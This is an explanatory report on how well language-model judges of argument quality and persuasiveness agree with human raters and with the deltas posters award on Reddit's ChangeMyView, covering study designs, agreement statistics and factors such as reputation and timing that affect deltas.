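# Language models as judges of argument quality, compared with the deltas awarded on Reddit's ChangeMyView

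## How a language model judges an argument, and how ChangeMyView awards deltas

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue a piece of writing. Developers train such programs further to follow instructions, as with the models behind ChatGPT. People also use these models to evaluate text. A school might use one to grade essays, or a debate site might use one to pick the most convincing reply. A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score texts, or to choose between them, in place of a human evaluator.

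A language model can judge an argument's quality or its persuasiveness. Quality is how good the argument is by some stated standard, such as sound reasoning or clarity. Persuasiveness is its power to change what a particular person or audience believes. It is usually hard to know whether a model's verdict on either is right, but ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, provides unusually good evidence about persuasiveness. Users there post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the original poster's view, wholly or in part, the poster marks it with a delta (Δ), the mathematical symbol for change. The deltas are public, so researchers can ask a model which replies were convincing and compare its choices with the poster's.

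### Why people want such judges

The main reason is cost. For *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff paid volunteers from an online panel to rate how positive or how toxic 1,200 sentences sounded. Each sentence was rated by ten people for sentiment or by fifteen for toxicity, about 15,000 ratings in total. Arguments are longer than single sentences, and people disagree about them more.

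Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of using language models as judges instead. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4 pairs of chatbot answers and asked which was better. It agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Language models have since been used as judges well beyond chatbots, including in search, recommendation and essay scoring, according to Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*.

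The 80% figure may not carry over to these other tasks. Zheng and colleagues measured which answer people preferred to receive from an assistant, and a person can prefer one answer to another without either having changed their mind. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also cite a recent analysis of papers on text generation, in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model as judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

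### Three ways to put the question

An invented example shows how the common formats differ. Suppose someone posts that public libraries should stop buying printed books because e-books need no shelves and so save money. Commenter A replies that many readers don't own a device for reading e-books. Commenter B replies that publishers often license e-books to libraries for a limited term, so the library has to pay again for a title it would have owned in print. The poster gives B a delta and explains that the argument about money no longer seems right.

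**Independent scoring** shows the model one reply at a time, with an instruction such as "Rate the persuasiveness of this reply from 1 to 10." *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical template for grading a chatbot's answer, in which the model must write out its reasoning before it gives a whole number. If the model gives A a 7 and B a 6, the researcher treats A as the model's choice because it scored higher, and counts a miss.

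The model's judgment depends a good deal on what else it receives. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) tried this format with the reply alone and with the title and body of the original post added, each with and without a request for an explanation. In the library example, a model given only the replies would not have the poster's reasons, which were about money. Whole-number scores also produce ties, which Labruna and colleagues broke by having a model reword both replies and scoring the new versions, repeating this until one scored higher.

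A judge's scores should be treated with some caution because they can depend on the rating scale. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed only the scale (from 1–7 to 0–100, for instance), a judge's average difference from the human ratings could change by as much as 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Such a shift doesn't affect a choice between two replies if it raises or lowers both scores equally, but it matters a lot if someone has decided in advance to use only replies scoring 7 or more.

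**Pairwise comparison** puts both replies in one prompt, with or without the post, and asks, "Which of these replies is more convincing, A or B?" The model answers with a letter, and some versions also allow a tie. Zheng and colleagues thought this format was better suited to small differences, which separate scores may not show. They noted as a drawback that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so ten replies make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225. The format also adds a variable that independent scoring avoids, the order of the two replies in the prompt.

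In **a yes/no prediction**, the model predicts the delta directly. It receives the post and one reply, and answers whether the reply changed the poster's view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) told the model to count a view as changed if the poster's original claim, as stated, no longer fully represented what the poster believed, whether the change was a total shift or a substantial adjustment. The model returned "true" or "false" with a short justification. Because the model judges each reply separately, it can answer yes to both A and B, or no to both.

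This last question is about an event, and a model could answer it differently from the other two without contradicting itself. It might rate A as the better argument, because access for poor readers matters more than licence fees, and still predict that B would earn the delta, because B attacks the reason the poster gave. So a wrong prediction about the delta does not show that the model misjudged the reasoning. What a study's results are evidence of therefore depends on the format it used.

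### How a delta comes about

Kal Turnbull, then a 17-year-old in Scotland, started ChangeMyView in January 2013. By March 2026 it had about 1.1 million visitors a week. Volunteer moderators enforce its rules, which are stricter than those of most online forums.

*ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) lists the rules for posters at the time. Posters had to explain the reasoning behind their view in at least 500 characters, personally hold the view, and be open to changing it. They also had to be willing to talk to those who replied, and be available to start within three hours of posting. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) describes the same requirements.

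Other rules apply to the people who reply, whom researchers usually call challengers. A direct reply to the post must contest at least one aspect of the view, however minor, or ask a clarifying question. Challengers may not be rude or accuse the poster of being unwilling to change. The requirement to contest the view helps researchers because it excludes direct replies that only support the poster, so nearly all the replies that a judge has to choose between are attempts to change the poster's view.

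A poster is supposed to award a delta if their view has changed "in some way", so a small concession counts as well as a complete reversal. The poster replies to the comment that changed their view, explains how and why it did, and includes either the Δ character or, as *Venire* (2024) describes, the typed command "!delta". According to *Change My Frame* (2024), a program called DeltaBot monitors the forum and registers a delta when a user signals one. DeltaBot also keeps a public leaderboard of how many deltas each user has earned.

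For *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected more than 20,000 of these discussions from the forum's first two and a half years. Readers can also award deltas, but Tan and colleagues counted only those from original posters. Most original posters gave none, and those who gave at least one gave 1.5 on average. A typical discussion had 54 replies.

### Why researchers check judges against deltas

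Tan and colleagues chose the forum because it combines features that other debate sites offer separately or not at all. Many people try to change the same person's mind about the same view, starting from the same stated reasons, so much of what usually varies between attempts at persuasion stays fixed. The person they are trying to persuade gives the verdict. That verdict applies to a particular reply, which is more useful than knowing only that someone's view changed during a long discussion.

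The usual alternative is to pay outsiders to read comments and label them as persuasive or not. Musi and colleagues used one such collection, of comments on Yahoo News articles, alongside ChangeMyView. As they point out, these labels show what language third parties find persuasive, but not which comments persuaded a participant. A delta comes closer to showing that, although a reply that received no delta may still have influenced the poster.

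Tan and colleagues used their collection to build the Winning Arguments corpus, a set of matched pairs that most later work uses. Each pair contains two replies from the same discussion, one that earned a delta and one that did not. The researchers picked the unsuccessful reply for its large overlap in vocabulary with the successful one, to hold the subject matter roughly constant and bring out differences in how challengers put their case. A "reply" here is everything the challenger wrote in that line of the conversation, which can be several messages. The version that Labruna and colleagues describe contains 4,263 pairs, 807 of them reserved for testing.

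### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure for matched pairs is pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the reply that earned the delta. Random guessing gives 50%. In pairwise comparison the judge picks a reply directly, while in independent scoring the researcher compares the two scores to see which reply the judge rated higher.

When the model makes a yes/no prediction about a single reply, researchers can report plain accuracy, the share of replies on which the prediction matches the record. This figure is not interchangeable with pair accuracy. Choosing within a pair is usually easier because exactly one of the two replies succeeded and the same poster read both.

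Many studies report Cohen's kappa instead, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, explains chance agreement by imagining that each observer decides by tossing a coin. In Cohen's version, each observer's coin comes up "yes" as often as that observer actually says yes.

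When exactly half the replies earned a delta, as in a set of matched pairs, the formula becomes much simpler. Suppose the judge says yes to a share *r* of all replies. A coin with that bias would agree with the record on half of *r* (the cases where both say yes) plus half of 1 − *r* (the cases where both say no). These always add up to one half, whatever *r* is. Putting 0.5 into the formula for chance agreement gives:

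kappa = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2 × accuracy − 1

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, 100 of the 200 replies have deltas. A generous judge answers yes to 70 of the replies with deltas and 50 of those without. It classifies 70 + 50 = 120 replies correctly, so its accuracy is 60% and its kappa is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. A strict judge answers yes to 40 of the replies with deltas and 20 of those without. It classifies 40 + 80 = 120 replies correctly, so it has the same accuracy and kappa, even though it answers yes half as often.

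Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they judge a reply persuasive. Chen and colleagues used 3,016 matched pairs and prompted each model to answer as the original poster. The error rates they report imply that GLM-4.7's answer was yes for about 33% of the replies and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's for about 80%. Their accuracies were 55.7% and 54.4%, which correspond to kappas of about 0.11 and 0.09. A kappa near 0.1 looks worse than an accuracy of 55%, but on balanced data the two figures carry the same information. Neither shows whether a judge answers yes too often or too rarely, so it helps to look at false positives and false negatives separately.

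The same conversion works for pair accuracy, provided that the winning reply comes first in half the pairs. It fails when the labels are unbalanced. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all their shared answers were "yes". When the same 53 agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa was 0.77.

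Most replies on ChangeMyView earn no delta. A judge that predicted no delta for every reply would match the record well over 90% of the time and have a kappa of exactly zero. Accuracy on matched pairs therefore can't be compared with accuracy on whole discussions without checking what share of the replies in each earned a delta.

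## Argument quality as readers and experts rate it

Most tests of language-model judges compare the model's verdicts with ratings from onlookers rather than with deltas. Onlookers are people who read or hear an argument that wasn't addressed to them personally, and they may be paid online workers, students, voters on a debate site or trained specialists. Some of these studies find that models match people well, and others that they do little better than guessing, partly because researchers define a good argument differently.

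### What "a good argument" can mean

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and sorts their standards into three groups. In the table, a premise is a statement given as a reason for a conclusion.

| Standard | What it asks | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | Do the reasons support the conclusion? | The premises are worth believing, they bear on the conclusion, and together they are enough to draw it |
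| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | Does the argument persuade its audience? | A credible author, emotional appeal, clarity, a fitting style, a good order |
| Reasonableness (dialectic) | Does the argument help to settle the disagreement? | The audience accepts this way of arguing, the argument moves the discussion forward, and it answers counterarguments |

The three standards and their eleven components, plus a rating for overall quality, make 15 dimensions.

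Cogency requires premises that the audience could rationally believe. They need not be true, because truth is often unclear. Reasonableness requires an argument to answer objections, but the possible objections may never run out. One solution is to expect answers only to objections that the author could have anticipated. In the library example, commenter B argued that e-book licences expire and the library has to pay again. By the standard of reasonableness, B should also answer the obvious reply that printed books wear out.

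A delta is evidence of effectiveness, and Wachsmuth and colleagues classified the ChangeMyView research by Tan and colleagues as work on effectiveness. They said the same of an earlier dataset in which online workers had marked the more "convincing" of two arguments. In their view, such labels are subjective and reflect an argument's effect on the reader. Long before, the philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca had asked whether a strong argument is one that wins the audience's agreement or one that ought to win it.

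### A fallacy that persuades and a sound argument that doesn't

Suppose a third commenter, C, replies to the library post that a nearby town replaced its printed books with e-books, and within a year the council closed the library. The poster finds this alarming and gives C a delta. C's reply is a fallacy, an argument with an error in its reasoning. One closure is not enough to show that e-books lead to closures, and the council may have had another reason. A judge that gave the reply 3 out of 10 for reasoning would be right, but a researcher who treated that score as a forecast of the delta would count it as a mistake.

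Wachsmuth and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with the argument that the death penalty is wrong because everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, and execution violates that right. The argument is clear, and its conclusion follows from its premises. Some people will still reject the first premise, especially if a real crime has upset them. Others may accept it but think a different consideration matters more. Someone who posts in favour of the death penalty on ChangeMyView has probably met this argument already and rejected that premise, so a delta is unlikely.

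The standards overlap. An audience that can't accept a premise has a reason to call the argument both less cogent and less persuasive, and Wachsmuth and colleagues cite research in which arguments with stronger evidence tended to be more persuasive. A judge that looks only at reasoning should therefore predict persuasion somewhat better than chance, though researchers have to measure how much better.

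### The first tests, in 2024

As part of the same work, three experts rated 320 short arguments from online debates as low, medium or high on all 15 dimensions. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, gave these arguments to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They also recruited 108 students, who worked from simplified definitions. The paper reports moderately high agreement between the models and the experts on most dimensions. Adding a model to a group of human raters also raised agreement within the group.

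The models' consistency, which the researchers presented as a further advantage, is weak evidence of good judgment. They ran each prompt at least three times and treated every run as a separate rater, and a model will often agree with itself. The models' ratings also depended on the prompt's wording. GPT-3.5 leaned heavily towards "medium" when given the experts' definitions, and gave "high" more often when given the students' version. PaLM 2 gave no rating in about 23% of cases, mostly because of its content policies.

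*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) compared four models with voters on debate.org, a now-closed site whose members read debates and voted on which side had made the more convincing arguments. The models judged 833 political debates by answering "Pro", "Con" or "Tie". GPT-4 agreed with the majority of voters 60.5% of the time, about as often as individual voters did (60.7%). GPT-3.5 agreed 42.7% of the time, Mistral 7B 37.7%, and Llama 2 24.9%, which is below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

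This was an early sign that a model could do as well as a typical reader, but the standard was low because the typical voter disagreed with the majority about two times in five. Some debates had only three votes, so one more vote could have changed the majority. Later researchers used longer texts, more raters per text and many more models.

### Debate speeches with 15 raters each

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings from 23 models with unusually good human data. The data cover 631 opening speeches, averaging about 600 words, on 76 topics. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems produced the rest. Fifteen experienced raters scored each speech from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. The models received nearly the same instructions.

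They first tested whether a model could replace one human rater. They took pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches and calculated a weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Then they replaced one member of each pair with a model and calculated it again. The average kappas were below 0.5 both between people and between people and models. Several models agreed with the human raters as well as the raters agreed with each other, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed with them more.

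The researchers also compared each model's scores with the average of all 15 raters, which is a steadier target than one person's opinion. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of speeches that the model and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. GPT-4.1 did best, with 0.66, which would mean the same order for 83% of pairs if there were no ties. More advanced models were not always closer to the raters. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.53, below the smaller and older GPT-4o-mini at 0.62.

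A model can rank speeches much as people do and still give them very different scores. Most of the stronger models gave lower scores overall than the human raters, especially to computer-generated speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human debaters about 4 on average, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 1.5, nearly two points less than people gave them. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the speeches less well than the larger Llama-3.1-70B but had a higher kappa, because its scores were spread more like the human ones.

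Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write new speeches and gave them to five of the best judges, all of which rated them above the human experts' speeches. The judges had done well on the original set, but the new speeches were more polished and more clearly organised than anything in it. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether readers would have agreed with the judges.

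### Rating each standard separately

A single score for "a good opening speech" mixes reasoning with style and other qualities. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tests logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality separately. Online workers had compared 1,271 short arguments on 20 topics in 13,952 pairs, choosing the better argument on each of the three standards or calling a tie. Twelve models with downloadable weights answered the same questions, with three styles of prompt.

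The researchers turned these choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for working out strengths from contests between two competitors. It gives every argument *i* a positive strength γᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An argument with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices and ranks the arguments by strength.

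The best judge was Llama-70B with a few worked examples in its prompt. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Always answering "A" produced a correlation of 0.12, so the model's judgments clearly reflected some of the workers' preferences.

Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 for this judge. That figure is hard to accept, because the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.29 for random answers and about 0.43 for always answering "A", when Cohen's formula should put both at or near zero. The percentages are more informative. The model agreed with the workers on 52.9% of comparisons, against 46.9% for always answering "A" and 35.8% for random answers. The workers chose A about 47% of the time, B about 40% and a tie about 13%. If the model's answers were split the same way, chance agreement would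 be about 40% and its kappa would be roughly 0.2.

The 52.9% figure is also hard to interpret. Only one worker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second worker would have agreed with the first. The model is close to the best possible result if people agree on such pairs 55% of the time, but it is a poor judge if they agree 80% of the time.

The model's agreement with the workers was almost identical on all three standards, between 52.8% and 53.0%. The standards may be equally hard to judge, or the model's three answers, and perhaps the workers' too, may reflect one general impression of each argument. Ocampo and colleagues acknowledge that the other standards could influence a model's answer about one of them, since the prompt didn't tell it to ignore them.

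Checking whether a model repeated its answers didn't help to identify good judges. Mistral-7B gave the same answer to every pair in all three runs, but with two of the three prompt styles it agreed with the workers less often than random answers did.

### Finding the parts of an argument

Raters can also answer narrower questions, such as whether a speaker gave any reasons at all. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), de Wynter and Yuan collected 51 debates, 38 between people and a language model and 13 between two models. Five professional annotators read the transcripts and named a winner. They also marked whether each argument had supporting reasons, whether those reasons were consistent and relevant, whether the speaker had answered counterarguments, and how strong the argument was.

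The annotators agreed closely about the arguments (average weighted kappa 0.86) but much less about who had won (0.41). GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 then did the same task from the same instructions. Their kappas with the human labels ranged from 0.0 to 0.6 depending on the model and the question, and the best model averaged only 0.3. All four often answered "no reasons provided" where the annotators had found reasons.

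The models also chose winners differently from the annotators. The annotators called 24% of the debates a draw, while GPT-4o did so in 2% and two of the models never did. The annotators' chosen winner was the side they had given more points for its arguments in 73% of debates, compared with an average of 55% for the models.

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that language models can persuade people without understanding the debate. The evidence is less direct than it sounds, because they deliberately used different models for debating and judging to avoid favouritism. GPT-4 Turbo, which did most of the debating, was not one of the four judges. The study does show that models from a family that produces persuasive arguments may still fail to label arguments as trained people do. However, a low kappa doesn't distinguish between a model that misunderstood the debate and one that applied the labels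 differently.

A model may pick the reply that most readers prefer but misidentify the reasons it contains, which matters for anyone who wants a judge to explain its choice.

### Combining several models

If one model is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and combine their verdicts. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

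0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Taking the majority vote of three judges raises accuracy from 60% to about 65% if their mistakes are independent, but accuracy stays at 60% if they always make the same mistakes.

Rescala and colleagues had good reason to combine their four models' answers, because the models disagreed a lot. When the models predicted voters' opinions, agreement between any two of them (kappa) was at most 0.27 in the published version. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to weigh the four answers. On the question of who had argued better, the combination scored 61.9%, compared with 60.5% for GPT-4 alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

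The paper's claim that combined models surpass people comes from another task, predicting which side a particular voter agreed with from the voter's background and other opinions. The combination reached 45.9% for opinions before the debate and 46.9% for opinions after it, compared with 39.3% and 39.9% for online workers. However, predicting opinions before the debate doesn't involve judging arguments.

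Sternlicht and colleagues found a similar limit. Combining three weak judges, with Kendall's taus between 0.38 and 0.40, raised tau to 0.45, but combining 15 strong ones gave 0.66, the same as GPT-4.1 alone. The strong models may be too similar for combining them to help. In the study by Ocampo and colleagues, the rankings from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-70B correlated at 0.82 with each other, but neither correlated above 0.48 with the human ranking.

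Agreement among models is poor evidence that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) gives an example from legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. Three human annotators gave scores within one point of each other on a five-point scale 87–91% of the time. The three model judges were also consistent with one another, but their scores followed a different pattern from the human scores. The study warns against using a model as a drop-in replacement for human evaluation.

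### The strongest case for model judges

The best argument for language-model judges is that people are unreliable too. In the human validation study for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people who had passed two attention checks compared pairs of arguments for persuasiveness. Two people judging the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time, while the model agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time.

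The gap between 56% and 72% exaggerates the model's advantage, because a majority is easier to match than a single person. A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose each person independently picks the generally preferred argument with probability *p*. Two people agree when both pick it or both pick the other one, so

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.56

which gives *p* ≈ 0.67. A typical person would therefore match the general preference about 67% of the time. The model's 72% is still better, but by about 5 points instead of 16.

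The researchers also made a fairer comparison by removing one person from the group and checking whether that person or the model agreed more often with everyone else. The model did at least as well in 84.1% of these comparisons. It was also more likely to choose an argument when a larger share of people preferred it. These results are a good reason to ask one model rather than one person when the goal is to learn what readers in general will find persuasive.

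Experts may not be a better alternative. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of legal arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the argument they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, or 56%. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall, and these were also the most persuasive to the models deciding the cases. But the models also seemed to respond to some features that the graduates did not consider important.

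People disagree most about which argument is more persuasive or who won. A model can match the average person on these questions fairly easily, because the average person doesn't predict other people's answers very well. De Wynter and Yuan's annotators agreed closely on whether an argument had reasons and whether those reasons were relevant, but the models fell well short on those questions.

### Onlookers and the person being persuaded

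All of these comparisons use onlookers' judgments. Suppose ten people read the two original replies to the library post, and seven prefer A's point about people who have no device. The poster, who cared about money, gave the delta to B. A model that chooses A agrees with most of the readers but fails to predict the delta. Asking a hundred readers would give a better estimate of what readers prefer, but the poster would still have found B more convincing. The same problem arises when onlookers rate comments taken from ChangeMyView itself.

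In De Wynter and Yuan's debates, listeners changed their minds much more often than the people who argued against a model. These debaters had chosen their own topics, preferably ones on which they held strong opinions, and on average only 7% said afterwards that they had changed their minds. The researchers then played audio versions of the transcripts to 15 listeners. In a typical debate, about 7 of the 15 said that their position had changed. Listeners who did not know that an AI was involved changed position 62% of the time, and even those who knew did so about 34% of the time. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because there were few listeners and some of the debates they heard were between two models.

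Rescala and colleagues found a similar pattern. GPT-4 was right 60.5% of the time about which side most voters thought had argued better. It was right 44.4% of the time about which side a particular voter agreed with after reading the debate, even with information about that voter's background and opinions. The two figures come from different sets of debates, and a voter's final opinion often just reflects what they already believed. Online workers who answered the question about individual voters were right 39.9% of the time.

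## What a delta records, and how well outsiders can predict it

A delta is more direct evidence of persuasion than an onlooker's rating, but it records only that one person reported some change of view and credited one reply with causing it. It doesn't show how much the view changed, whether the change lasted, or whether the same reply would have persuaded anyone else.

### What the poster reports

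*Change My View?* (2026) separates three kinds of change that can earn a delta, though all three look the same in the data. The poster in the library example might drop the view. They might modify it, and say that libraries should stop buying printed reference books but not other printed books. Or they might concede that commenter B has a good point about licences and still think that e-books are the better choice overall.

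The poster also has to work out which reply was responsible, and this isn't always clear. Guo, Zhang and Singh (2020), in *In Opinion Holders' Shoes*, describe a poster who thought that random encounters, a feature of games such as Final Fantasy, were bad game design. An early challenger replied that the feature had survived because people liked it, but the poster ignored this. Two others argued that the feature was addictive and that fun is subjective. When another challenger observed that many people enjoy that sort of thing, the poster suddenly felt sentimental about random encounters and didn't quite want them to go. The first and last challengers had made much the same point, but only the last got the credit. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the gradual influence of the comments in between.

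Upvotes measure something different from deltas, since any Reddit user can upvote or downvote a comment without giving a reason. Readers can upvote a reply because they already agreed with it, so a high score may show only that many readers shared its opinion beforehand. Because upvotes combine many people's reactions, they are closer than deltas to the onlooker ratings that most tests of language-model judges use. They can also affect deltas indirectly by influencing the order in which Reddit displays replies.

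Original posters are also an unusual group. They have volunteered to have their views challenged, and *Change My View?* adds that they tend to be fluent in English and that non-Western issues are under-represented. A reply that earns a delta from one of them might not persuade someone who hasn't volunteered.

### How the matched pairs were made

Tan and colleagues illustrate the matched pairs in the Winning Arguments corpus with two replies to a user who argued that drivers should be free to choose any speed as long as they aren't reckless. One challenger listed practical problems, such as who decides what is reckless and how courts would assign blame after a crash. The other, who got the delta, described a road on which some drivers do 35 miles an hour and others want to do 65, and argued that speed limits let drivers know what to expect.

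To find the unsuccessful reply with the most similar vocabulary, the researchers compared opening replies by their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between two replies is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The researchers left out very common words such as "the" and "of". If one reply has 40 distinct words, the other has 50, and they share 15, then 75 distinct words appear across the two and the similarity is 15/75, or 0.2.

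They dropped opening replies of fewer than 50 words to avoid clarifying questions and other trivial cases. They also required at least ten challengers and at least three unsuccessful attempts before the poster's last reply, so that the poster had probably seen some of the arguments that failed. The training pairs came from discussions up to 7 May 2015, and the test pairs came from the following months. Arnaudo and colleagues were still using the same pairs in 2026.

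Shared vocabulary is only a rough control. The two replies about speed limits use similar words but make different points, so a judge choosing between them compares content as well as style. The researchers also didn't have enough data to match replies by length. In pilot tests, annotators found pairs matched by vocabulary easier to compare than pairs matched by length.

### What the wording can predict

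Tan and colleagues then tested how well simple statistical models could pick the winner from the text. Their baseline was a "bag of words" model, which uses how often each word occurs and ignores word order. It picked the winning opening reply in 59.6% of test pairs. Always choosing the longer reply did about as well, at 60%.

A model that used only the overlap between each reply and the original post reached 65.1%. Its features measured shared words in several ways, such as a fraction of the reply or of the post, and treated very common words separately from content words. Winning replies tended to use different content words from the post but similar common words. New content words may be a sign of new information, as "publishers" and "licence" would be in the library example, where the poster had written only about shelves and money.

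Length doesn't explain this result. When the researchers cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, the length rule could do no better than chance, or 50%, but the overlap features still reached about 64%. Even after this cut, winning replies also contained more links and calmer language. These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim that adding links would win a delta.

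When a model receives everything the challenger wrote instead of only the opening reply, choosing the longer text is right in 66% of pairs. A language-model judge with a pair accuracy of 65% would therefore beat this length rule on opening replies but fall slightly short of it on whole exchanges.

### What else affects a delta

In discussions with at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Early entry also helped first-time participants, so experienced users arriving sooner may not fully explain the advantage. Early challengers can also make the obvious points before anyone else does. The advantage is much smaller within the matched pairs, where a rule based only on order of entry was right in 54.3% of the training pairs.

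Challengers who went **back and forth with the poster** a few times did better than those who wrote once, but long exchanges almost never ended in a delta. About one in 3,000 challengers succeeded after writing five replies, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more did. A short exchange may show that the poster is interested, while a long one may mean that neither side is changing its mind. Because the length of the exchange depends partly on the poster, it isn't simply a quality of the argument.

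ChangeMyView shows the number of deltas a user has earned beside their username, so the poster can see a challenger's reputation. *Influence via Ethos*, a study of over a million debates, estimates that ten more deltas raise a challenger's chance of success by 31% over the platform average. Manzoor (2020) puts that average at about 3.5% in *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation*, a talk on an earlier version of the study, so the increase is roughly one percentage point.

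Good arguers earn more deltas, so the effect of reputation is hard to separate from that of skill. To separate them, Manzoor looked at how early each challenger had entered past discussions. Those who usually arrived late had fewer chances to build a reputation, however well they argued. The analysis also adjusted for the text of the reply and the challenger's past success rate. It still assumes that arriving late in the past affects success now only through reputation.

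Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022), in *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, avoided this assumption by running an experiment. With the moderators' consent, they hid the delta counts of a random half of 19,965 challengers for about ten weeks. The effect depended on how many deltas a challenger already had:

| Earlier deltas | Number of challengers | Effect of hiding the count on the success rate |
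|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 18,892 | No clear effect |
| 10–39 | 844 | Up 1.2 percentage points (84%) |
| 40 or more | 229 | Down 2.3 percentage points (41%) |

A very high count therefore seems to help a challenger, while a middling count seems to hurt. This only partly agrees with *Influence via Ethos*, which found that more reputation helps on average. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the two groups with clear effects are small, and the researchers set the group boundaries after seeing results for seven narrower groups. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that posters respond to something besides the argument, and a language-model judge that receives only the text lacks that information.

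The poster's openness matters too. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) asked people for their opinions on topics such as gun control before and after they read an argument. Readers who started fairly neutral moved by 0.51 points on average, compared with 0.43 for those who started near either end of the scale. The difference is small, but the effect of factual and emotional arguments also varied with the reader's personality.

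This openness is very hard to predict. Tan and colleagues tried to predict from the original post alone whether anyone would change the poster's view, and their best AUC was 0.54. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a pilot test, people asked which of two posters was open to persuasion did no better than guessing.

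A poster's openness to persuasion is a bigger problem for yes/no predictions than for matched pairs. The same poster read both replies in a pair, so stubbornness lowers the chances of both. How well an argument suits the poster's personality can still decide which reply earns the delta.

Guo and colleagues trained a model to find the comments that earned deltas in whole discussions, which gives some idea of how much these outside factors matter together. The model's AUC was 0.73 using only features of the language and 0.84 using only features of the context, such as a comment's place in the discussion and its author's standing on the forum. The context score is slightly inflated because one of those features identified the poster's own comments, which the model could rule out immediately.

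### Why a missing delta is weak evidence

In *Storytelling in Argumentative Discussions*, Nabhani, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2025) found that 10,369 of the 1,017,724 comments they kept from the collection by Tan and colleagues, or about 1%, earned a delta. Manzoor's 3.5% is higher because Manzoor treats a challenger's whole exchange as one attempt. In Manzoor's count, 23.5% of posts led to at least one delta.

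Many of the other 99% of comments weren't attempts to persuade, since the total includes the poster's own replies and side conversations. A good argument can also fail to earn a delta for several reasons.

The poster may never have read the losing reply in a pair. Tan and colleagues' filters make it likely that the poster was still taking part, but they don't show that the poster read that particular reply.

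The poster may also have changed their mind before reading a reply. Suppose a fourth commenter, D, explains the cost of e-book licences better than B did, but an hour later. The poster has already given B a delta for that point, so D has little left to change. A judge that prefers D's reply to B's would be marked wrong, even if D's would have persuaded the poster more easily had they read it first.

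The poster may also have changed their view slightly without saying so. They might forget to award a delta, think the change too small, or dislike conceding in public. Guo and colleagues point out that the forum cannot force anyone to award one.

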